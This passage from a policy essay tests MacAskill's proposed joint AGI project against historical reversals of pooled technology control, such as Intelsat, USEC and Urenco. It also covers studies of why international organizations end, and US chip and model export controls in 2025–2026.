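A joint AI project would give its contractors similar opportunities. If the members of MacAskill's project voted to privatize it, the companies that had developed AGI under contract would be the obvious buyers. They would know better than the project's board what the models could do and how much testing remained. If an outside bidder argued that a model was unsafe or overvalued, the board might have to ask the contractor whether this was true.

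They could also benefit without a sale, because a researcher who learned a better training method on the project could use it in the company's own products. The American conditions for ICO, such as separate staff and accounts, would help, but ideas are harder to keep inside a project than satellites are.

Contractors might equally want the project to last forever. The limit on training models outside the project would protect them from competitors, much as national monopolies protected many signatories. A contractor might therefore exaggerate the danger of letting others train models, and officials would find that claim as hard to check as a claim that the danger had passed.

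Governments already depend on these companies. In July 2025 the US Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. But such contracts do not always give companies power over the government. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the department declared the company a risk to its supply chain.

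People move between government and AI companies in both directions. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. In 2025 the US Army made four technology executives part-time officers, including one from OpenAI and one from Meta. That year the White House also gave its AI adviser, the investor David Sacks, a waiver under the same law that had covered Timbers. The *New York Times* reported that Sacks or his firm had kept stakes in 449 companies with ties to AI. His spokeswoman said that he had followed the rules and that the job had cost him money. Governments need people who understand the technology, and many of those people own shares in companies that work on it. A waiver lets governments hire them but doesn't reduce the conflict of interest.

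AI companies and their investors are also spending heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million in 2025, ahead of the 2026 midterms. It opposes state-by-state regulation, and its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill. Meta committed $65 million to state races. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports candidates in favour of AI safeguards.

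These sums show what the donors want, but not what they have obtained. The industry is divided, but the companies that want fewer rules had committed about nine times as much as Anthropic. A project's contractors could use the same methods to influence the legislatures that would have to approve its budget or its sale.

USEC's sale suggests that putting the Treasury in charge is a worthwhile precaution, since it seems to have produced a good price. A clawback could recover more money for the sellers. If members sold an AI project for $1 trillion and it was worth $2 trillion three years later, a clause giving them half the gain would return $500 billion. The clause would not improve safety, though, because the new owner would still profit from releasing models early.

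For that, a project would need its own technical staff who could examine the evidence and had no prospect of shares or jobs in the successor. USEC's board had no such staff. Any safety duties that outlived a sale would also have to be specific. A body that remained after the sale could check whether a company had passed a required test before releasing a model, much as IMSO checks the distress service. It could do very little with a general promise to develop AI responsibly.

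## What the cases share, and what kept other arrangements in place

Most of the reversals had mixed causes. USEC's managers, for example, helped choose their company's owners, but Congress had already ordered the sale, and foreign competitors had been taking customers from the American enrichment plants since the 1970s. Judging all eight cases by the same rule makes it easier to see which causes recur.

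A trigger explains why the decision came when it did, an enabling condition made the decision easier, and other drivers shaped only its form, such as who took over or which controls went first. A driver counts as absent if there is no good evidence that it pushed decision-makers towards a reversal. Each case has at most one trigger, and a question mark means the evidence is thin.

| Case | Fading threat | Diffusion | Outside system | Fiscal pressure | Opinion against state ownership | Capture |
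|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat | Enabling | Enabling | Trigger | Absent | Form | Absent |
| Inmarsat | Absent | Enabling | Enabling | Trigger | Enabling | Form |
| Landsat (1984) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Enabling | Trigger | Absent |
| USEC | Enabling? | Enabling | Enabling | Trigger? | Enabling | Form |
| CoCom | Trigger | Form | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Encryption limits | Absent | Enabling | Trigger | Absent | Absent | Absent |
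| Blurring of GPS | Enabling? | Enabling | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| US nuclear monopoly | Absent | Enabling | Absent | Enabling? | Form | Absent |

Some of these codes are debatable. Congress ordered USEC's sale in a 1996 spending law while it was trying to cut the deficit, but many members also disliked federal enterprises on principle. Landsat is coded as having no outside system in 1984 because France did not launch SPOT until two years later. Software companies lobbied hard against the encryption limits, but this does not count as capture because they lobbied openly and there was no successor for them to own. None of the six drivers triggered the reversals on GPS and the nuclear monopoly. A scheduled review probably set the date for GPS, and the nuclear monopoly loosened when a new president wanted to offer the world a peaceful use for the atom.

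| Driver | Trigger | Enabling | Form | Cases out of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | 0 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Opinion against state ownership | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Fading threat | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Outside system | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Fiscal pressure | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Capture | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Every case has at least two drivers, and the average is just over three. Diffusion is the most common driver but never the trigger. Capture appears only at Inmarsat and USEC, where insiders could expect shares or better pay in a private successor and where other drivers were already pushing towards a sale. If the four doubtful codes were removed, the fading threat and fiscal pressure would each drop to two cases, and diffusion would be the only driver for GPS.

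Which drivers applied also depended on what was being given up. CoCom, the encryption limits and the blurring of GPS were restrictions with nothing to sell, and only the first three drivers affected them. The change in opinion about state ownership affected all four enterprises, and fiscal pressure affected three of them.

These counts are weaker evidence than they look. Five of the eight reversals were purely American decisions, and the United States was the leading member in the other three arrangements. Most of the reversals happened in the same two decades. The drivers also cause one another. A rival can hardly build a competing system until the technology has spread, so every case with an outside system also has diffusion. Government debt made privatization attractive, and early sales then made the policy more acceptable. All eight cases were chosen because control ended or loosened,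 so a driver that appears in nearly all of them may be just as common where control lasted.

### Which drivers come first

The technology usually spread before control over it loosened, often by many years. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, four years before Atoms for Peace. Academics invented public-key cryptography in the 1970s, more than twenty years before companies could export encryption of any strength. France and West Germany had their own communications satellite in orbit by the end of 1974, a quarter of a century before Intelsat's members decided to privatize.

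Working rivals took longer to appear, because a company needs capital, customers and often a licence as well as the technology. PanAmSat did not launch its first satellite until 1988. Capture also tends to come late, because nobody can seek a stake in a successor until one seems possible. Timbers asked for his waiver at USEC three years after Congress told the corporation to prepare for a sale.

Opinion and money have no fixed place in this order. In 1969 Nixon wanted private companies to take over enrichment, and the sale came 29 years later. A threat can also fade at any time, and that can end control much faster. Companies in CoCom's member countries had been complaining for decades when the Berlin Wall opened, and the members agreed to close CoCom four years later.

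Landsat is the exception, because money and conviction came before there was a foreign rival or much of a market. That may be why the government had to take the programme back, since nobody else could do the job yet.

### Urenco and the sale that did not happen

Urenco enriches uranium for power companies, as USEC did. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed in the Treaty of Almelo to develop the technology together, and they set up the company in 1971. The British and Dutch governments each own a third of it, and two German utilities, RWE and E.ON, share the rest. A committee of the three governments supervises matters affecting security or the spread of nuclear weapons, according to the UK government's *Government to proceed with Urenco sale to realise value for the taxpayer*.

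Most of Urenco's owners tried to sell their stakes in the 2010s. Britain became serious about selling in 2009, when its finances worsened and the prime minister, Gordon Brown, put its stake on a £16 billion list of public assets for sale, according to World Nuclear News' *UK decides on Urenco sale*. It decided to go ahead in April 2013. The German utilities that owned shares wanted to sell because Germany was giving up nuclear power, according to World Nuclear News' *Netherlands to sell Urenco stake*. The Dutch said in 2012 that, for security reasons, they preferred to keep the existing owners. They changed their minds in May 2013, as the Carnegie Endowment (2013) reported, and Dutch officials pointed out that the owners would earn more by selling together, because a buyer would pay extra for control.

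But the Dutch government had promised its parliament that it would take no irreversible step until it had secured the public interests at stake. That November it expressed doubts about the sale. Then a member of parliament from the governing coalition said she saw no reason to sell, and City A.M.'s *Urenco stake sell-off plan stalls again* noted that all the owners would have to agree. In October 2014 they agreed to test the market. A Reuters report reproduced by the WISE Uranium Project, a campaign group, put the possible price at up to €10 billion and named a group led by Urenco's former boss among the likely bidders. No sale followed, and ownership is still split into three equal parts.

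Urenco therefore faced fiscal pressure, commercial rivals and an insider who wanted to buy, much as USEC did. But the US government could sell USEC by itself, whereas any one of Urenco's owners could block a sale. A second difference was that the danger was hard to forget in the Netherlands, because in the 1970s the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken centrifuge designs from a Dutch contractor to Pakistan, which used them in its nuclear weapons programme. The veto explains the delays better than the final outcome, since by 2014 every owner was willing to look for buyers. Demand for enrichment had fallen after the Fukushima accident, which may have made the price lower than the owners hoped.

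A sale would not have ended pooled control entirely. The British government said the three governments would keep supervising the company under the treaty, whoever owned it.

### Warheads, particle physics and two smaller satellite systems

The plants that make nuclear weapons are an even closer comparison with USEC, because the Atomic Energy Commission was responsible for both enrichment and warheads. The government later sold the enrichment business, but it has never sold the weapons plants, although contractors run them for a fee. Several drivers were present. The threat faded after 1991, the United States cut its stockpile by about half over the next decade, and eight other states now have the bomb. Britain moved towards privatization in 1993, when it handed the management of its weapons establishment to contractors, but it took the work back in 2021.

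Warheads have no lawful private customers, so rivals could not take business away from the plants that made them, and investors could expect to earn money from owning the plants only by charging the government. When the threat faded, the United States made fewer weapons and closed plants instead of selling them. Each new country with the bomb gave the existing nuclear powers another reason to keep tight control of their own weapons, whereas each new foreign encryption program made the American limits on encryption look more pointless.

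CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has repeatedly had money trouble since twelve states founded it in 1954. Yugoslavia left in 1961 to avoid paying its contribution, and Spain left in 1969 and returned in 1983. In 1996 Germany, facing the costs of reunification, got the members to cut their contributions. The members could shrink CERN but not easily sell it, because it has no paying customers. It publishes its results, and its convention forbids military work, so it never depended on a threat or on keeping a secret. When the World Wide Web, invented by one of its researchers, turned out to be useful, CERN gave the software away.

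Two satellite organizations also stayed under their members' control. Von der Dunk notes that neither Arabsat, which belongs to the Arab states, nor the Soviet-led Intersputnik was fully privatized. Intersputnik adopted a structure like Intelsat's original one, in which satellite operators handle the daily business. Both organizations faced competition from outside systems. Some of Arabsat's members, including Egypt and Qatar, launched competing satellites, and Intersputnik lost its main patron when the Soviet Union dissolved.

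The motives of Arabsat's and Intersputnik's owners are poorly documented, but both organizations clearly differed from Intelsat. Arabsat's shareholders are governments, which care about who carries Arab television, whereas many of Intelsat's signatories had become companies with shareholders of their own. Intersputnik mostly leased its satellites, so it had little to sell, and in 1997 it brought in private money through a joint venture with Lockheed Martin. No member of either organization could pressure it as the United States pressured Intelsat with the ORBIT Act.

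Outsiders had much the same technology in all five of these arrangements, so the presence of diffusion in seven of the eight reversals is poor evidence that it ends control by itself. Competition was not enough either, since three of the five had commercial rivals. The enterprises that governments gave up all had a powerful owner that wanted a change and could either act alone or press the others. They also had a private buyer or shareholders who expected to make money, in Landsat's case with a subsidy. The five that lasted seem to have lacked at least one of these two conditions. However, they are a hand-picked group too, and a different five might suggest something else.

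### How international organizations end

Larger samples avoid that problem, though they ask a slightly different question. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2020), in *What kills international organisations?*, followed 561 intergovernmental organizations founded between 1815 and 2006. By 2016, 216 of them had ended. Shocks were a leading cause, as the share of existing organizations that ended in each period suggests:

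| Period | Conditions | Share ended, per decade |
|---|---|---|
| 1914–1923 | First World War and its aftermath | 35% |
| 1929–1938 | Great Depression | 22% |
| 1939–1949 | Second World War and its aftermath | 27% |
| 1968–1978 | Relative calm | 8% |
| 1979–1988 | Relative calm | 6% |
| 1989–1998 | End of the Cold War | 18% |
| 1999–2016 | Relative calm | 6% |

Young and small organizations were more likely to end, and security organizations were more than twice as likely to end as technical ones, such as those that set standards. The study's abstract also lists weak central structures as a risk, but the detailed comparisons support this only in part. Among organizations that existed in 1939, those that ended during the next decade were slightly more centralized than the survivors. The pattern for young organizations did not hold between 1989 and 1998, the period most like that of the eight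 cases, when 10% of organizations under ten years old ended, compared with 18% of all organizations.

The estimates come from a hazard model, which compares the risk of ending for organizations of the same age:

h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(βx).

Here h₀(t) is the baseline risk at age t, x is some feature of the organization, and β measures how strongly x affects the risk. An earlier version of the research, *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018), put β at −0.032 for each additional member state. At that rate, an organization with 9 members would have about 1.9 times the risk of one with 29, since e^(0.032 × 20) ≈ 1.9. The true effect is probably smaller, because the study counted members at the end of each organization's life. Failing organizations lose members and successful ones attract them, so size is partly a result of success.

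In the same model, security organizations face about 2.2 times the risk that technical ones do, or 3.8 times if organizations whose work passed to a successor count as survivors. Technical bodies are often replaced by new ones with similar tasks, while security bodies tend to disappear along with their purpose, as CoCom nearly did.

*Institutional design for a post-liberal order* (Debre and Dijkstra, 2020) covers 150 organizations, 36 of which had died outright by 2014. In the period since 1945, organizations with more than 50 staff had about a 90% lower risk of death than smaller ones. Only four organizations that large had died, among them the League of Nations. Debre and Dijkstra also expected flexible treaties, such as those that are easy to amend or withdraw from, to help organizations survive, but they found no such effect.

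Officials can find compromises, lobby for money and look for new tasks, so a larger staff plausibly helps an organization survive. The size of the effect is less certain, partly because states give more staff to organizations they value. The researchers also coded an organization as small when they found no sign of a sizeable staff. Since records are poorest for organizations that failed, this may have exaggerated the difference.

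A large staff does not necessarily protect public control. Intelsat was a big organization, and its managers complained about the constraints of working in one. USEC's managers wanted to run a private company. Employees defend an organization when they would lose out if it ended, but some may prefer to own shares in its successor.

Survival studies also give little idea of how much a treaty organization will still control, and are most useful for judging how long it is likely to last. Intelsat's treaty body remains as ITSO, so a researcher who asks only whether an organization still exists could count it as a survivor, although it no longer has any satellites. The studies don't cover most of the cases here. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's definition requires a written charter, which would exclude CoCom, and five of the other six cases were national programmes.

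### When a leading member leaves

A pooled arrangement may depend on one state for most of its money or technology. *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) analyzed 532 organizations and found that withdrawals do not generally make an organization more likely to die. The remaining members often agree with one another more after a dissatisfied state leaves. An earlier draft, *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, counted 130 organizations that had died, only 12 of them after a member withdrew. The state later returned in 40% of withdrawals.

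The exit of a founding member raises the risk that an organization will collapse, which the researchers attribute to a loss of leadership and legitimacy. Surprisingly, the exit of an economically powerful member is associated with survival. The researchers explain this by arguing that a powerful state's departure can prompt reforms or bring the remaining members together, and that the state may then return. Powerful states may also be more likely to leave organizations that are strong enough to manage without them, in which case the departure itself doesn't help the organization survive.

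### A small new club for AI

MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" would combine several of these risks. It would be new, have nine founders, serve a purpose close to security, and decide ordinary questions by majority vote. Debre and Dijkstra found that organizations with majority voting were much more likely to die in their first years than those that decided by consensus, although they were safer after about a decade.

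The historical odds are still better than that list suggests. Of the 561 organizations in the earlier Eilstrup-Sangiovanni study, 47, or about one in twelve, ended within ten years of being founded. Even if the risk for an AI project were three times as high, it would have a three in four chance of lasting a decade. MacAskill asks for a monopoly only long enough to get through the most dangerous period. The greater risk is that the project would survive but lose its monopoly, since it would have capable rivals from the start.

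Research findings on withdrawals conflict when applied to the United States, the member that matters most. It would be both a founder and by far the largest economy in the project, so one finding suggests that its exit would be dangerous and the other that it would not. Its exit would probably be fatal. Most organizations can carry on without their richest member by spending less, but this one would lose the companies that build its models and many of its datacenters.

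An AI project could not easily be protected in the way CERN is, because people already pay large sums for AI. It could become more like CERN by doing only research and testing and leaving commercial models to others, but then it would not control the frontier. If it served only governments, as warhead programs do, it would have to give up most of AI's economic benefits.

The Bank for International Settlements, a bank for central banks, offers a more practical model. Seven countries founded it in 1930, mainly to handle Germany's reparations for the First World War. The reparations ended two years later. In 1944 the conference that created the International Monetary Fund called for the bank to be closed, partly because it had helped Germany during the war. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni attributes its survival to its having its own income and a second task under its statute, promoting cooperation among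 central banks, whose governors lobbied to keep it. An AI project could likewise begin with a second purpose that would still be useful after the project had lost its lead, such as testing any member's models for dangerous abilities.

The project's members could also adopt a stricter rule on selling. Under the two-thirds rules in MacAskill's draft, the United States could block a privatization alone, but it would take four of the other founders to do the same. At Urenco, any one owner could refuse. If every decision required unanimity, a single member could stop the project from tightening its safety rules. Requiring unanimity only for transferring the models to a private owner would avoid that problem, but a member could still leave and build its own.

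## Controls on AI that governments have already loosened

No joint AI project exists yet, but the United States has limited exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and in 2026 it briefly restricted two AI models. It has often changed course since the start of 2025.

| Date | Decision by the US government | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Issues a worldwide licensing rule for AI chips | Tighter |
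| April 2025 | Requires a licence to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for that market | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Withdraws the worldwide rule | Looser |
| July 2025 | Agrees to license the H20 | Looser |
| January 2026 | Opens the way for sales of the stronger H200 to China | Looser |
| 12 June 2026 | Orders Anthropic to keep foreigners off two models | Tighter |
| 30 June 2026 | Withdraws that order | Looser |
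| August 2026 | Finishes an unpublished framework for seeing models before release | Tighter, though officially voluntary |
| November 2026 | Requires licences for chips in foreign datacenters that serve Chinese companies | Tighter |

The executive branch made all nine decisions without a vote in Congress.

### The worldwide rule that never took effect

The Biden administration issued its AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, five days before it left office. The rule would have required a licence to export certain advanced chips to any country and created the first export controls on model weights, according to *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe. Eighteen close partners would have had fairly free access to chips, while most other countries would have faced limits on how many they could buy.

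Companies had until 15 May to comply. Two days before the deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, said in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status".

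The diplomatic complaint had some basis, since the European Commission had objected in January that the rule left some EU members out of the top tier. Nvidia, which dominates the market for AI chips, had also attacked the rule that month. But the rule never took effect, so nobody can check whether it would have stifled innovation.

The change of president triggered the withdrawal. The previous administration had issued the rule in its last week, so it was unlikely to have many defenders in the new one. Of the six drivers, hostile opinion is the closest, although the new administration objected to regulation, not to state ownership. A fading threat can't explain the withdrawal, because on the same day the bureau warned companies about the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips and of letting Chinese developers train models on American ones.

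### Selling the H200 to China

In August 2025, after the US government had agreed to license Nvidia's H20 chip, Nvidia and its competitor AMD promised the government 15% of their revenue from licensed chip sales to China. On 8 December, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25%.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for exports of certain advanced chips to China. The seller had to certify that exports would not delay American orders, the buyer had to screen anyone who used the chips remotely, and an independent American laboratory had to test each shipment. A seller could ship China at most half as many units of a chip as it had shipped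 to American customers, so China could receive up to a third of the two countries' combined supply. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips stayed off limits.

American law forbids the government to charge for export licences. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* suggests this may be why the government collected its share as a tariff. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and the chips had to enter the United States for testing before going to China, so the government could tax them as imports. Mayer Brown (2026) describes the 25% tariff, which Trump proclaimed in the same week as the rule.

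This was fiscal pressure only in a very weak sense. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Even if the tariff applied to the full sale price, it would have raised $600 million, or $2.4 billion a year at that rate, which is little more than 0.1% of the federal deficit. The money made the permission easier to defend in public, but a government short of cash would not have expected much from it.

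The evidence for company lobbying is better. Reuters reports that the decision followed months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. In 2025 Nvidia had also lobbied, with White House support, against the Gain AI Act, which would have put American buyers ahead of Chinese ones. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), Senator Jim Banks, who sponsored the act, later told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million on the campaign. Banks was an opponent in that fight, and Huang said he did not recall the comment that Banks was quoting back to him. Software companies lobbied in the same way over encryption, and by the same standard Nvidia's lobbying falls short of capture.

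Trump had also met China's president, Xi Jinping, in the autumn of 2025, before he announced the sales, and Reuters describes the arrangement as negotiated by the two governments. Relations had eased somewhat, but the stated aim of the January rule was still American technological superiority. Allowing H200 sales looks more like making a concession in a wider bargain than lifting a control that had lost its purpose, and none of the six drivers quite covers such a concession.

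### What Chinese chip output showed

Nvidia's main argument combined diffusion with competition from an outside system. The company argued that if Chinese developers could not buy American chips, they would build on Huawei's, and American companies would lose a huge market for good. Huang said on a podcast in April 2026 that conceding this market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, gave a similar reason for the January rule. He said in a bureau statement that controls should change with technology and that the sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem".

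The rule contains no estimate of Chinese production, and the law let the bureau issue the rule without inviting public comment. Kessler, the responsible official, had told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, though he warned against taking much comfort from this. So a Chinese alternative existed before the decision, but by his estimate it was far from meeting Chinese demand.

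Later events weaken the argument further. Beijing restricted imports of the H200 to depend less on American technology. When the rule appeared, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, was already saying that China was rejecting the chip (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). By November, Reuters reported, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter mainland China. Even at $20,000 each, those chips would be worth $12 billion, five times Nvidia's licensed sales for the quarter, so either Nvidia had not counted most of them in that quarter's sales or the estimate is too high.

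China kept promoting its own chips after the United States allowed Nvidia to sell there, but Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia's. According to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026), they were trying to rent Nvidia-powered computing outside China before Washington could stop them. Their hurry suggests that they did not have enough good domestic chips.

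### Smuggling and the turn in Congress

Federal prosecutors unsealed a chip-smuggling case the same day Trump announced the H200 sales, as Introl's *BIS H200 Export Policy Shift* points out. The number of chips smuggled into China is very uncertain. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, put the 2024 figure at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand.

Nvidia long maintained that nobody was diverting its most advanced chips to China. On 3 December 2026 its CEO, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee he now believed people were smuggling computers containing those chips, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He said he had learned in 2024 that the government was investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Huang maintained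 that Nvidia had complied with the export rules, as Mollman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*.

Smuggling complicates the arguments both for and against export controls. It shows that chips get past the controls, which critics can use to argue that the controls only reduce American companies' sales. It also shows that buyers will take legal risks to get the chips, which they would be unlikely to do if Huawei's were as good and as easy to buy. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, drew the second kind of conclusion. In his opening statement, he also complained that Chinese developers were using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (*Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, Hendrix, 2026).

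By then the government had begun to close that route. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced chips in datacenters that provide significant computing power to companies with Chinese headquarters or parent companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also restored some earlier licence requirements and added new ones for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with exceptions for American companies there. The announcement from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. It is odd for a department to credit others with its own regulation, and the announcement came when lawmakers were attacking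 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as too lenient.

The immediate cause seems to have been a scandal. Huang lost his post in November after reports of a relationship with a Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspected of spying for China, an allegation Beijing denies. Nvidia later reinstated Huang. The scandal may well explain why Scott backed the chip measures for the first time on the day of the hearing, as Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) noted. But it cannot have prompted Banks's AI Overwatch Act, which he had got into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026).

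In early December 2026, three chip bills were set to join the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. As Faisal describes them, the AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block other licences. The Chip Security Act would require companies to track exported chips. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of Dutch and Japanese chipmaking machines and give those allies 150 days to align their own rules.

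The January permission is still in force, but Nvidia told investors on 17 November that it was no longer shipping licensed chips of this generation to China, and gave no reason. The sales had stopped before Congress passed any ban.

### Two models withdrawn for less than three weeks

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the public version of a model called Mythos 5, in June 2026. Days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar the company from giving foreigners access to either model, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. Anthropic turned both off for everyone, presumably because it could not quickly check each user's nationality. AP's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026) called the order the government's most significant step so far to restrict advanced models.

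The government did not publish the order, but Anthropic said the order cited national security authorities, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Lutnick withdrew the order on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Lutnick's letter, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, refers to the bureau's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* adds that Anthropic had added more safeguards.

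According to the official account, the developer fixed something that reduced the danger, and the control ended because it had worked. That would make this case unlike any of the eight historical ones. But this is only an assertion, because outsiders have seen neither the original evidence nor the evaluation that changed officials' minds.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the model did not seriously frighten officials, and that they were continuing their feud with Anthropic over military uses of Claude. The feud did predate the order. But two weeks after the order, OpenAI confirmed that it would release GPT-5.6 only to a limited group of government-vetted organizations, which suggests that officials were worried about more than one company.

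Commercial pressure is even harder to establish. Anthropic had strong reasons to want its models back on sale, and RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such restrictions could let Chinese rivals take over foreign markets. No published evidence shows that officials lifted the order for either reason.

The government was also using a law poorly suited to AI models. Export controls apply to a list of items, and according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, the category for model weights was to come from the AI Diffusion Rule. The administration had withdrawn that rule a year before it needed the category. The category might not have helped anyway, because it would have covered only closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, more than most Claude models of 2026 needed.

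### Whether the United States now licenses models

An executive order in early June set up a framework for developers to give the government access to frontier models before release. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares the order with an earlier draft. The administration loosened the control before it began by cutting the time allowed for the review from 90 days in the draft to 30 in the final order.

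Many observers dispute officials' description of the framework as voluntary. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the order created an involuntary system of approval before release, and cites the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, reached the same view, as did Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The Center is a think tank on the left that agrees with the Foundation for American Innovation about little else.

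An analysis in Just Security makes the contrary case on legal grounds. It notes that the order disclaims any mandatory licensing and cites no statute that would permit it, and argues that the courts would quickly stop the government if it tried to require permission without such a statute.

Both sides can be right, because a company may ask for permission that no law obliges it to seek. The June order showed that the government could take a model off the market within days of its release. A developer that has spent heavily on a new model would rather wait 30 days than risk that, whatever its lawyers think of the government's powers. The best evidence is that OpenAI complied even though it said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

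The system still lacks much of what makes licensing useful. The administration finished the framework in early August but didn't publish it, and in early November was refusing to release details, according to *The Information*. Without published tests, developers can't know in advance what will get a model approved, and outsiders can't tell whether a refusal is about safety or politics. Axios' *AI+ Government* calls the result a "shadow AI policy", in which the government intervenes in one company's affairs at a time.

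The framework also shows that officials' views on regulation don't alone determine how much control a government takes over AI. This administration made opposition to AI regulation central to its policy, then took more control over the release of models than its predecessor had. Officials seem to have set aside their beliefs about regulation once a model worried them.

### What unilateral rules can show about a treaty

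These are weak precedents for a joint project. The same administration made every decision after January 2025, so those decisions are closer to one case than to several. The rules were months old, and the state owned nothing that it could sell or that managers could hope to take over, so most of the pressures that ended pooled control of Intelsat and state control of USEC were largely absent.

The rules also changed so fast because they were easy to change. Kessler could suspend a worldwide rule by instructing his staff, and Lutnick could lift the controls on two models with a letter. The two-thirds rules in MacAskill's draft would slow both reversals and fixes. The United States took months to respond to reports of remote access in Southeast Asia, and nine founders would probably have taken longer.

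The withdrawal of Biden's worldwide rule is more directly relevant, because MacAskill's draft also sorts countries into tiers. Outsiders that accept the draft's training limit would have the same grievance as countries in the rule's second tier, although their share of the profits would soften it.

Members of a chip coalition would also have reason to distrust its leader, the United States. In January 2026 it gave up part of its own export control on China and took a share of the sales. Under the MATCH Act it would press the Netherlands and Japan to restrict their companies, although the Dutch company ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China. CoCom's members also had suspicions about whose industry the rules protected. A coalition agreement could address this distrust by requiring members to notify the others before licensing a restricted sale, as CoCom did, and by barring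 them from taking a share of the proceeds.

The June order excluded all foreigners, including citizens of Britain, Japan and the other proposed founders. If American companies built a joint project's models on American soil, the United States could issue a similar order without needing any votes on the project's board. That order could deny the other members access to models they partly owned, a problem that a treaty would have to settle at the start.
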